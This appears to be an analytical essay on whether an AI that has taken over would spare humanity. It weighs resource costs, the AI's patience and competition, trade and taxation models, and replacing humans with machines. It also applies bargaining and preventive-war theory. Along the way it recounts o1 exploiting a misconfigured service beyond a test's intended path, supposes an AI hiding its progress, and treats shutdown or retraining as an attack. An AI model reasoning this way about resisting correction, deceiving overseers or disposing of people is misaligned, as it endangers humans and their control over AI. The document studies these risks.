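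Turchin calls this the price of humans' atoms, but nearly all of it is material for the space station. He puts the mass of human bodies at a billion tons, or about one part in 12 trillion of the material easily available nearby. Both figures are shares of that nearby material, so they can't be compared directly with Christiano's estimate. The whole habitat is at most about one part in 10³⁷ of the matter in all the reachable stars.

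People in a shelter would need little energy. Yudkowsky points out in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would power everyone's body. By Ord's figures, that is one part in 250,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food and recycling air would take more, but all of today's civilisation uses about 12 trillion watts, which is only one part in 17,000 of that sunlight.

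A habitable Earth is the most expensive of the three. If the AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, it has to leave a gap for Earth's light, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The calculation is simple, because seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc 6,400 kilometres in radius on a sphere 150 million kilometres in radius:

(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI with that much less power would need about 14 milliseconds longer to collect a year's worth of sunlight.

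An AI may lose more by leaving Earth intact than by letting sunlight reach it. Turchin thinks Earth is doomed if an AI is in a rush to build a large Dyson sphere, because the asteroids and the moons of the giant planets together weigh much less than Earth. He adds that even a benevolent AI might be in a rush. But lifting material out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy, so the asteroid belt may be a better source of most raw materials. Greenblatt expects that preserving Earth would probably still take less than a billionth of all resources, which leaves room for a delay of almost five years.

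### When a tiny cost is worth paying

A small cost is still a reason not to spare humanity, so an AI needs something to set against it. Let C be the cost of sparing humanity as a share of all reachable resources. Let p be the probability that living humans bring the AI some benefit, and let B be the size of that benefit, measured in the same way. If nothing else is at stake, preservation pays when

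pB > C

Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that keeping humans alive will gain the AI an extra thousandth of all resources. The expected gain is then a ten-millionth of all resources. That is 100 times the loss if sparing humanity uses up a billionth of all resources, and 6,000 times the loss if it only delays the AI by a month. Turchin's estimate is much higher. He thinks it safe to say that humans are worth 1% of all the resources available to an AI, but he doesn't derive the figure and admits that much of their value is hard to calculate.

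The same arithmetic applies to reasons to kill. Let q be the probability that living humans cause the AI a loss, for instance by building a rival, and let L be the size of that loss. Preservation now pays only if

pB > C + qL

If there is also a one-in-10,000 chance that living humans will make the AI lose a thousandth of all resources, the expected gain and loss cancel out. Sparing humanity still uses up a billionth, so the AI does better to kill everyone. But if the chance of the loss were just over 1% lower than the chance of the gain, the AI would do better to spare humanity. If sparing humanity instead meant a one-month delay, a difference of one part in 6,000 would be enough.

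If sparing humanity would take very few of an AI's resources, almost any imbalance between its other reasons for and against doing so would therefore decide the matter. The small amount of resources needed doesn't show that the AI would spare humanity. Christiano's main complaint about Soares's post is that it concentrates on resources when "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate".

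Even a tiny risk of total failure can matter as much as years of delay. Ord says that humanity should accept a year's delay if it raises the chance of surviving until launch by one in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, a one-in-5-billion risk that living humans cause an AI to lose everything would be as bad for the AI as a year's delay. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If serious trouble meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion risk would be as bad as five years' delay. The risk left after precautions could then outweigh the delay and the precautions combined. But Christiano's estimate is "much less" than one in a billion, and serious trouble need not mean losing everything.

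Turchin answers that the reasons for sparing humanity and the reasons for killing it aren't symmetrical, because the AI can make the risk from humans as low as it likes. But the AI would have to reduce that risk faster than the expected benefit of sparing humans shrinks, and nobody knows how quickly either would fall.

### Killing later

A better reply is Turchin's point that an AI can postpone killing humanity but can't undo it. Waiting lets the AI learn more while it can still choose either way.

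The value of this depends on what the AI might learn. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will discover a use for living humans worth a thousandth of all resources. If it discovers no such use, it kills them later. Let s be the probability of this discovery, w the cost of waiting and r the probability that humans ruin all the AI's plans in the meantime. Ignoring the small cost of keeping people alive afterwards, waiting pays if

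sB > w + r

The left side is a billionth. If the AI has to wait a month, w is a sixtieth of a billionth, so if waiting carried no risk, the option would be worth 60 times what the AI loses by waiting. But if humans have even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the AI's plans during that month, it does better to kill them at once.

An AI that already controls the world might well face a smaller risk than that, but a newly escaped AI would face a much greater one while other laboratories are close to building a rival. The case for waiting is therefore weakest when the AI is young, which is also when Turchin considers it most dangerous.

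Turchin tries to close this gap by arguing that a young AI would also lose by killing everyone. As long as it depends on human power stations, killing humanity would shut it down too. Once it no longer depends on them, perhaps as a cloud of tiny machines in the ocean, even nuclear weapons couldn't destroy it. He thinks there is probably no period when an AI could survive without humans but humans could still destroy it, and that any such period would be very short. This is a fair answer to the danger from weapons, but it leaves out the possibility that humans will build another superintelligence, which could threaten an AI long after bombs no longer could.

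Another difficulty is how long the AI should wait. Turchin recommends postponing every irreversible act until the AI has either finished improving itself or explored and completely modelled the whole universe, whichever comes first. Exploration would give humanity plenty of time, because reaching even half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years at the speed of light, by Ord's calculation. But the AI might finish improving itself much sooner.

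However, the AI loses less by waiting as time goes on. Most of the loss comes at the beginning, while it has to hold back its industry for the sake of people on Earth. Once its probes are on their way and its factories are elsewhere, leaving the solar system alone means giving up only about one star in 10²¹. If humans might one day be worth a thousandth of all resources, a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of that would be enough to justify keeping them. But a one-in-10²¹ risk of losing everything would cancel the expected gain. No realistic AI could estimate such small chances reliably, so the formula is not a useful guide at this point.

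Turchin also argues that the AI could postpone a difficult calculation by sparing humans. To find out whether killing them would benefit it, the AI might have to model the universe and simulate other AIs, which could use more resources than it would gain from the humans' atoms. If it spares them, it can leave the question until it has a galaxy's worth of computers. This works only if the AI already suspects that humans might matter, because otherwise it would have no difficult calculation to postpone.

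Even when an AI benefits from waiting, scans of people might preserve much the same option with fewer resources. Turchin suggests that an AI that needs Earth's material to get started could upload everyone first, use the material, and recreate Earth later, when resources are less scarce. For an AI that only wants to keep its options open, keeping people alive is worth the extra resources only if scans might fail or if it might someday need a population that has never been interrupted.

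### A hole in the Dyson sphere

In his essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's output with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he has $170 billion. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for its other goals. If it didn't care about anything on Earth, it would have no reason to accept that loss.

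In terms of the inequality, pB is zero in this case, so no positive C, however small, is worth accepting. The argument is valid, and it refutes the claim that an AI will spare humanity just because C is small. Yudkowsky himself says that this is a narrow point, and that Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit "if he wanted to". The essay also denies that humans could get their sunlight through trade, but that is a dispute about B, which a small C doesn't settle.

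Even if Arnault gave money away at random, any particular recipient would probably get nothing. He would run out after fewer than three billion gifts of $77, and there are many more things than that he could spend $77 on. Similarly, the small share of resources needed to spare humanity doesn't make humanity a likely choice for an AI that uses a little of what it has on arbitrary causes. But because humans built the AI, it may be more likely to care slightly about them than about an arbitrary object.

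Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He says that if a company built an AI that was content with one solar panel in the woods, it would call that AI a failure and build another. His main example is a security test that OpenAI gave its model o1 in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control service and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI to solve harder problems also makes it more tenacious.

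The example is good evidence of persistence on an assigned task, but weak evidence of how much of anything the model would want once the task was finished. Yudkowsky also makes two broader arguments. A lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that isn't lazy. And if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, at least one will probably have no limit, so the AI can always do a little better with a little more energy. The second argument makes it more likely that the AI will want the whole Sun. But having more varied goals also makes it more likely that one of them concerns people, and that goal would need very little weight to justify a gap in the sphere.

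An AI that slightly favours sparing humanity might still never get around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing very minor aims unrelated to the rest of their work, even when those aims need very few resources, because attending to them takes effort in itself. He thinks such neglect by an AI is plausible but unlikely, since an AI planning a huge industrial expansion may be better at keeping track of small priorities.

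### AIs that can't spare a month

All these sums assume the AI is patient. Suppose instead that it has a discount factor of 0.99 per year, and that sparing humanity would delay everything it wants by a month. The AI would then lose about one part in 1,200 of what it values, which is 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe. The one-in-10,000 chance of gaining a thousandth of all resources would no longer come close to making up for that loss.

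Such an AI would also have little interest in distant galaxies, because a gain a thousand years away would be worth less than a twenty-thousandth of the same gain now. Most of what it wanted would have to come from the solar system, where Earth is a large part of the easily available solid material. Sparing the planet could then mean giving up a large share of everything it cares about. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over and more likely to accept a deal from humans. Christiano mentions an even harder case, an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre and would not accept any number of other planets instead.

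Even a patient AI could lose a lot by delaying if it has competitors. Suppose two AIs are fighting for control of everything, and sparing humans would reduce one side's chance of winning from 50% to 49%. That AI would lose a hundredth of all resources on average, ten million times the billionth in the earlier example. Christiano points out that a competitor that moves a couple of days faster barely changes the total available in the long run, but may end up with a much larger share of it. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares replies that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner would soon have no rivals, and sparing humanity would again set it back about as much as a short delay.

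## What could living humans give a superintelligence?

If sparing humanity takes less than a billionth of the resources an AI could ever reach, humans don't have to be very useful to be worth keeping. They might work for the AI and hand over what they make, or it might learn from them. Either would give even an indifferent AI a reason to keep them alive.

### Trade with a partner that is worse at everything

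A superintelligence could presumably do every job better than a human, so it may seem to have no use for human labour. David Ricardo showed in 1817 why this doesn't follow. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates Ricardo's point with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both:

| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns |
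|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| **Sylvania** | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Each ends up with the same food as it would without trade, for less work.

The swap works because the countries give up different numbers of buns to make hotdogs. Freedonia gives up 22.5 buns for every 10 hotdogs it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 15. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hotdogs, even though it makes them more slowly than Freedonia.

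*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the principle of comparative advantage to AI. Even if an AI could produce zinc more efficiently than people, it might leave that work to them and use its computing power to design nanomachines or solve problems in interstellar engineering.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but says it assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist. Workers need food, land and energy, and the hotdog example leaves out what Freedonia could make if it took Sylvania's resources. The example shows that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by leaving it alone, but Freedonia might do better still by conquering it. Yudkowsky says that Europeans who reached the Americas didn't necessarily profit more from the inhabitants' labour than from the land. He thinks it would be odd if humans could turn Earth's share of sunlight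 into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could itself.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Ricardo's theory doesn't apply to such cases, so they don't refute it. Ricardo's countries own themselves and can refuse to trade, so neither has to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than self-sufficiency. The post contrasts this with a model in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator still gives each country the work it is relatively best at, but the alternative for the Portuguese is now death. We can therefore use comparative advantage to predict which jobs a superintelligence would give humans if it kept them alive, but not whether it would keep them alive or pay them.

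### Why a thief might leave something behind

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that even an AI that can steal from humans often does better by holding back. The AI in his example gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. He analyses four situations, each worse for humans than the one before.

At first, humans can still punish the AI. It chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and humans then decide whether to punish a theft, for example with fines, a cap on electricity or the loss of internet access. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from punished theft, so it will trade if it expects punishment. But it should expect punishment only if the theft would hurt humans more than punishing it would. An AI could exploit this by stealing amounts too small to be worth punishing. Thompson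 accepts that humans might tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime.

Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI may therefore prefer to take little enough that people stay. This protects humans only if they can leave and some rival would take less from them, perhaps because it needs little zinc. Thompson notes that the AIs could also collude.

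If humans can't leave, their protection has to come from the AI's interest in what they will produce later. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity because he can tax it. Let S be the AI's gain from taking everything once, and T the yearly tax it could collect instead. After losing everything, people have less reason to produce, so the AI can then take only a smaller amount, s, each year. Let δ be its discount factor. The two policies are worth:

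Taxing every year: T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

Taking everything: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which we can rearrange as:

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67, so an AI will prefer to tax humans if it values a gain next year at more than two-thirds of the same gain now. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be at least that patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

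But a long-lived AI may still lose control of humanity to a rival. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99, but the chance of such a loss is 40% each year. Next year's tax is then worth only 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, of this year's, so the AI does better to take everything now.

Most people could survive under a patient monopolist, but they wouldn't govern themselves, and their lives might not be pleasant. Thompson describes the tax as a kind of theft, since people get nothing in return, and he says the same reasoning applies to slavery. The AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough. It might even commit to a fixed tax schedule to give people a reason to invest. It would also limit pollution enough for people to keep producing. That would address the worry about industrial heat only if human output were worth more to the AI than the industry it had to restrict.

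In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. If humans produce a surplus, it will steal it, so they produce just enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. Thompson bases this model on Peter Leeson's research on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Let E be the AI's gain from buying zinc, I its gain from ignoring humans and doing something else, and β its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance if:

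βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I / E

If E is 50 and I is 40, the AI has to value the later gain at 80% or more of the same gain now.

This result depends on limits the model places on the AI. The AI can't force people to work, though a real superintelligence probably could. It also can't take back any of its payment, because the game ends when humans deliver the zinc. And if the AI can do just as well without humans, I is at least as large as E, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

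Thompson concludes that humans face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, can't flee from it and can't count on its patience. But this conclusion assumes that the AI wants something humans make. He briefly considers a self-sufficient AI whose industry harms people as a side effect, and suggests that humanity might bribe it to do less damage. It is hard to see what humanity could offer if the AI has no use for human resources.

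### Machines on the same land

In Thompson's model, the monopolist can rob or tax humans but can't replace them. We add replacement as an option below, so that extension and its numbers are ours.

Suppose the AI takes everything humans have and spends K on machines that use the same land, energy and materials. From the following year, the machines yield M a year after their own upkeep. This policy is worth:

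S − K + δM / (1 − δ)

The AI gains more from replacing humans than from taxing them if:

S − K − T + δ(M − T) / (1 − δ) > 0

If M is greater than T, the last term grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A patient enough AI will therefore replace humans however expensive the machines are to build. Suppose S, T and s are still 100, 40 and 10, and the machines cost 500 to build and yield 50 a year. The three policies are then worth:

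| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax humans | Replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −350 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | 4,550 |

An impatient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them. With these numbers, the AI switches from taxing people to replacing them once its discount factor exceeds about 0.978. Patience protects humans in Thompson's model, but it makes an AI more dangerous if the AI has better uses for their land.

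The AI can gain by replacing people with machines that produce less, because T is only what remains for the AI after people have consumed what they need. If people produce 70 and consume 30, the AI gets 40, whereas machines that produce 55 and use 5 for upkeep leave it 50. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about horses, which may produce something useful but worth less than the hay they eat.

If T stays above M, a patient AI will go on taxing humans. This is likely while the AI still depends on human factories and machines would be slow and expensive for it to build. Human labour may therefore give a new AI a good reason to keep people alive. But that reason weakens as the AI's technology improves, and an AI that expects this can tax humans until it is ready to replace them.

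Human output is also tiny compared with what an AI could eventually produce. Civilisation today uses energy at a rate equal to about one 20-trillionth of the Sun's output. An AI that could reach 10²¹ stars or more would gain far less from even a permanent tax on human output than it might lose from the month's delay involved in keeping Earth livable. Human labour would make up for that delay only if it let the AI begin expanding at least a month sooner, which it might well do while the AI has little industry of its own.

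### Ants, horses and tractors

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks this comparison misidentifies the obstacle, because ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, driving pests away from crops and carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and guesses that they would work for $5, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, the million ants could move about 70 grams a day, more than her estimate of the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor.

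Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or offer them something in return, and they may not have the memory to keep a promise. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't face the main obstacle. She adds that force can't get us most of the services ants could provide, because killing ants gives us little but dirt and crumbs. Even a creature with no skills may be worth dealing with if it will leave when asked, since that saves the trouble of killing it.

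Grace's ant example is a good answer to the claim that the strong never gain by trading with the weak. But ants would be worth hiring because they can do things we can't. Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that we would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She hopes that point comes well after AIs become very powerful, so that humans still have niche uses for a while.

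Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. He claims that an AI will trade with us only until it can turn our atoms into a better trading partner. In the model above, he is predicting that M will exceed T. He adds in a footnote that the replacement could be a drone that doesn't ask for anything in return. He also says the AI might kill us before it had anything better to make from us, to stop us from building another AI.

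Horses are the main historical precedent for being replaced. According to US Department of Agriculture figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026), the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 4.1 million in 1954, while the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million. The American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023* puts the equine population at 25 million in 1920 and 3 million by 1960. Farm machinery was a major cause of the fall, though Soares attributes it to the car. Csorba, in the Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, writes that mechanical power had almost completely replaced these animals.

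These totals don't show how much of the decline came from owners slaughtering horses and how much from breeding fewer foals. Horses often live for 25 years or more, so reduced breeding could account for a large part of it. An AI that no longer found humans profitable might likewise let their numbers dwindle, but it would have a reason to act faster if it feared that humans would build a rival.

Horse numbers later recovered somewhat, reaching 6.65 million in the United States in 2023, according to the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*. Thoroughbred breeding began to rise steadily in the 1920s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation, even while work horses were disappearing. A farmer can plough a field with a tractor instead of a horse, but someone who wants to race horses still needs horses. This fits Soares's point that the horses still alive are here because people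 like them. An AI that wanted humans only for their labour could, like the farmer, use machines instead.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that humans are unlikely to share the fate of horses. Tabarrok says engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas AIs will be far better than humans at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so both can gain by specialising. To show that workers are rarely interchangeable, he cites estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, but just under 2 between high-skilled and low-skilled humans. He adds that humans, unlike horses, can use new technology. He also expects humans to own the AIs and spend much of the new wealth on things other humans provide.

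An AI takeover would end that ownership, and whoever then held the wealth would not have to spend it on human work. Specialisation and better tools could increase what humans produce, and so increase T, but the same technology could increase M even more. Tabarrok says that humans might produce more and still earn less if AI made their products cheap enough. He also reports that two of his critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett, think human labour could become worth less than it takes to keep a person alive. His argument may be right about wages in an economy where people keep their property, but it provides little reason for an AI that has seized everything to keep feeding humans.

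### Humans as something to learn from

An AI that can supply its own materials may still want information it can't produce. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a speculative post on LessWrong, argues that this would lead almost any superintelligence to spare humanity. An agent learns by finding patterns that summarise many observations, as a law of physics does. Better patterns improve its predictions, which helps it pursue any goal. According to the post, an AI can't find new patterns by running simulations, because they only work out the consequences of what it already knows. It needs complexity from outside, which is scarce. Stars and gas planets have little of it, and life on Earth and human civilisation are the richest known source.

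The post gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that might meet a rival somewhere in the universe that wants to make screwdrivers. The paperclip maximiser can't predict which patterns would help it win, so if it destroyed humanity, it would lose training data that could help.

The post also predicts that the AI would interfere with people as little as possible, because interference would contaminate the data. It would first make itself safe, then leave Earth quietly and keep watching while it spread elsewhere. This would support the fourth degree of preservation, a self-governing humanity, which the arguments about labour don't. But the AI would also have to stop people from building a rival, and doing so by controlling their research would interfere with one of the most interesting things they do.

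The weakest step is the claim that simulations can't teach an AI anything new. The post's example is a program that plays chess against itself, but AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 purely by self-play, became much stronger than any human and discovered good strategies nobody had taught it. An AI could gain a lot by working out the consequences of what it already knows. Complexity also isn't useful just because an AI can't predict it. Nobody can predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay, but a longer list of decay times wouldn't help a paperclip maximiser.

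A commenter on the post asked how likely it was that a flourishing society of happy humans would be the best way to arrange molecules to produce interesting surprises. The AI might learn more from humans forced to be creative, from a more compliant species it had engineered, or from a machine designed to behave chaotically. The reply was that interference spoils the data, just as text written by other models spoils a language model's training data. That is a reason not to tamper with a sample the AI wants to observe. But scientists often interfere on purpose, because experiments can reveal causes that observation alone can't. An AI that wanted to understand people might therefore have a reason to experiment on them.

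An AI that wants to learn from humans may not need them alive. Suppose it scans everyone in detail and then kills them. Its scans contain information from the real world, so it can learn something new by running them as simulated people. It could also run the same town a thousand times and change one thing each time, which it couldn't do with a living population. For this AI, information is a sufficient reason to keep people alive only if:

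value of learning from living people − value of learning from scans and records > extra cost of keeping people alive

The difference on the left could be large if the scans missed something important or the simulations drifted from how real people behave. But it would shrink as the AI's scanning and computing improved. Written archives without simulations would be a poorer substitute, because the AI could learn from them only what somebody had recorded.

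The AI may also learn less from people over time. Suppose the first year of observation is worth 1,000 times the resources it uses, and each later year is worth 10% less than the one before. Observation stops being worthwhile after 66 years. Even if the first year is worth a million times the resources it uses, observation stops being worthwhile after 132 years. The calculation doesn't apply if humans keep producing equally informative discoveries and art. But a superintelligence that has already learned how humans think may not find those discoveries and art new.

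Humans might be more valuable as evidence about other evolved species. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that Soares had left out the "instrumental value for trade and science" of keeping humans. An AI that expects to meet aliens, or AIs built by aliens, would want to know what evolved minds tend to value and what sorts of AIs they build. Humans are the only known example of an evolved species that built advanced AI. Even slightly better predictions could be worth far more than a billionth of an AI's resources if they helped it avoid a war.

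This is a better reason to study humanity than a general appetite for complexity, because it gives the AI a use for the information. But much of the evidence is historical, and fossils, genomes and records of how people lived, fought and designed AIs would still exist if everyone were dead. The AI could also use simulations to test how humans would have developed in other conditions. After an AI takeover, living people might not be very representative of a species that has yet to build a superintelligence, because their lives would have changed. And however long the AI watched them, it would still have only one species to generalise from. If the AI instead wanted to sell human minds to aliens, stored copies might again be enough.

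All of these arguments treat information as a means to some other goal, but an AI could also value learning for its own sake. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. Such an AI wouldn't need humans to be useful for anything else.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of their book's online supplement. They don't expect a superintelligence to be curious by default. A chess program can win without feeling determined, and an AI could investigate the world without finding anything fascinating. This is a reason to doubt that curiosity will appear by itself, but it doesn't rebut Musk's argument if developers manage to build curiosity in. Their main objection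 is that even a curious AI would find more interesting things to do with our matter and energy. If it did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, they think the outcome would probably be horrible, because an AI can be interested in people without caring about their welfare. They also say an AI that valued us as historical relics might preserve our brains or keep a digital record of our atoms.

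Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection assumes that a curious AI would put all its resources into whatever it found most interesting. It might prefer variety instead, as a museum keeps many different exhibits rather than copies of its best one. With more than 10²¹ stars to explore, it could easily leave one planet as it was. But it would keep humanity alive only if it found living people more interesting than scans of them it could run whenever it liked, and even then a small population might be enough.

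## Could humans and a stronger AI both prefer a bargain to a fight?

An AI that gains nothing from living people would still have to get rid of them, and they might fight back. It could lose machines or time, or even be defeated. Humans would probably lose much more. Both sides could therefore do better by agreeing to terms close to the likely result of a war without fighting one.

Political scientists developed this idea to explain wars between states. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight when both sides know that fighting will destroy some of what they want. Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025) says that scholars who once pictured states as seeking victory now understand war as a failure of bargaining.

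### What each side would accept

Suppose everything that humans and an AI are competing for is worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.95, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.02 by fighting. The expected value of war is then 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 for the AI and 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 for humans. Any split that gives the AI between 0.93 and 0.97 is better than war for both.

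More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning, a its cost of fighting and b the humans' cost. Both sides prefer a split to war if:

p − a < AI's share < p + b

The width of this range is a + b, the total cost of fighting. Some acceptable split therefore exists as long as war costs anything, even if one side is far stronger. But the AI will never concede more than (1 − p) + a, which is the humans' chance of winning plus the AI's own cost of fighting. That amount vanishes as the AI's victory becomes certain and cheap:

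| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 7% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Humans might still be able to live on a tiny share of the resources. Leaving Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth of what a patient AI could reach, and the AI would concede that much to avoid a war in which it had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. But it would concede less if it expected the surviving humans to cause trouble later.

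Fearon's result also assumes that neither side likes gambling. Suppose the AI values a share at its cube, so that half of everything is worth only an eighth as much to it as the whole. It would then need a share of about 0.976 to match what it expects from fighting. Humans would rather fight than let it have more than 0.97, so no deal is possible. An AI with diminishing returns would accept less. If it values a share at its square root, for example, it will settle for about 0.865.

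### Why the two sides might fail to agree

Fearon considers three reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war: private information, an inability to commit, and stakes that can't be divided.

Private information matters because each side bases its demands on its own estimate of who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 95% but humans put theirs at 20%, the AI will demand at least 93% of what is at stake and humans at least 18%, which adds up to more than the whole. Here, a deal becomes impossible once humans overrate their chances by more than four percentage points, which is the share the two sides together would lose by fighting.

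Humans and the AI could compare evidence, but each side has reasons to mislead the other. Humans might bluff about a hidden off switch. An AI that proved its strength by revealing a security flaw would give humans a chance to fix it. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), he points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that humans and AIs have never fought a war, and that they may analyse information very differently.

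Fearon is less convinced that indivisible stakes cause many wars. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but his side can compensate the other with money or land. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Humans and an AI might draw lots for control of the only factories that could make chips for a rival AI. But if humans won the draw, the AI could still go to war and expect 0.93, so it would have no reason to honour the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes should be seen as commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one side would have an incentive to break it.

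A commitment problem can arise simply because each side does better by striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 97% if it attacks first and 90% if humans do. With the same costs as before, the AI now needs a share of at least 0.95 to keep the peace and humans need at least 0.08, so no split can satisfy both. Lower costs of fighting make this problem worse, because peace is possible only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the two sides' total costs.

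### Bargaining with a growing power

The hardest commitment problem for humans and AIs comes from how quickly AIs may gain power. Fearon's model of preventive war shows why a promise of generous treatment may not help.

Suppose humans and an AI divide a new pot worth 1 every year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so all the pots from now on are worth 10 in total. The winner of a war gets every pot from then on, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting. The AI would win with probability 0.3 this year but 0.95 from next year onwards. If humans attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 = 6.8.

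If humans wait, the AI can demand 97% of every pot from next year on, because humans would do no better by fighting then. Even if the AI gives them all of this year's pot, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27 to them, far less than attacking now.

Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave the AI about 30% of each pot. But nobody could make the AI keep to it next year. If p₁ is the AI's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later and δ the discount factor, humans do better to attack at once when:

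δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

In the example, the left side is 0.555 and the right side is 0.002. Humans attack because they fear the peace terms they would later have to accept, even though they don't expect the AI to attack them. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Goldstein expects AI power to shift especially quickly. More data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability, and AIs may improve themselves. An AI that understood the danger of a preventive attack might hide its progress, adding a private information problem to the commitment problem.

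The roles could be reversed after an AI takeover, when humans would be the potential rising power. Soares argues that an AI would kill humans before they could build a rival, which would be a preventive war. Humans could promise not to build a rival, but the AI would have little reason to believe them.

Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid being attacked by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength. An AI might accept a cap on its abilities, for example, or humans might hand over their chip factories. Either could make peace possible, though humans who surrendered control of their technology would give up part of their self-government to survive.

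### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs legal rights to reduce the danger of war. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. He and Goldstein are concerned with AIs of roughly human ability, which might defeat humanity but couldn't count on it. They give the following illustrative payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

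| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. "Attack" here includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

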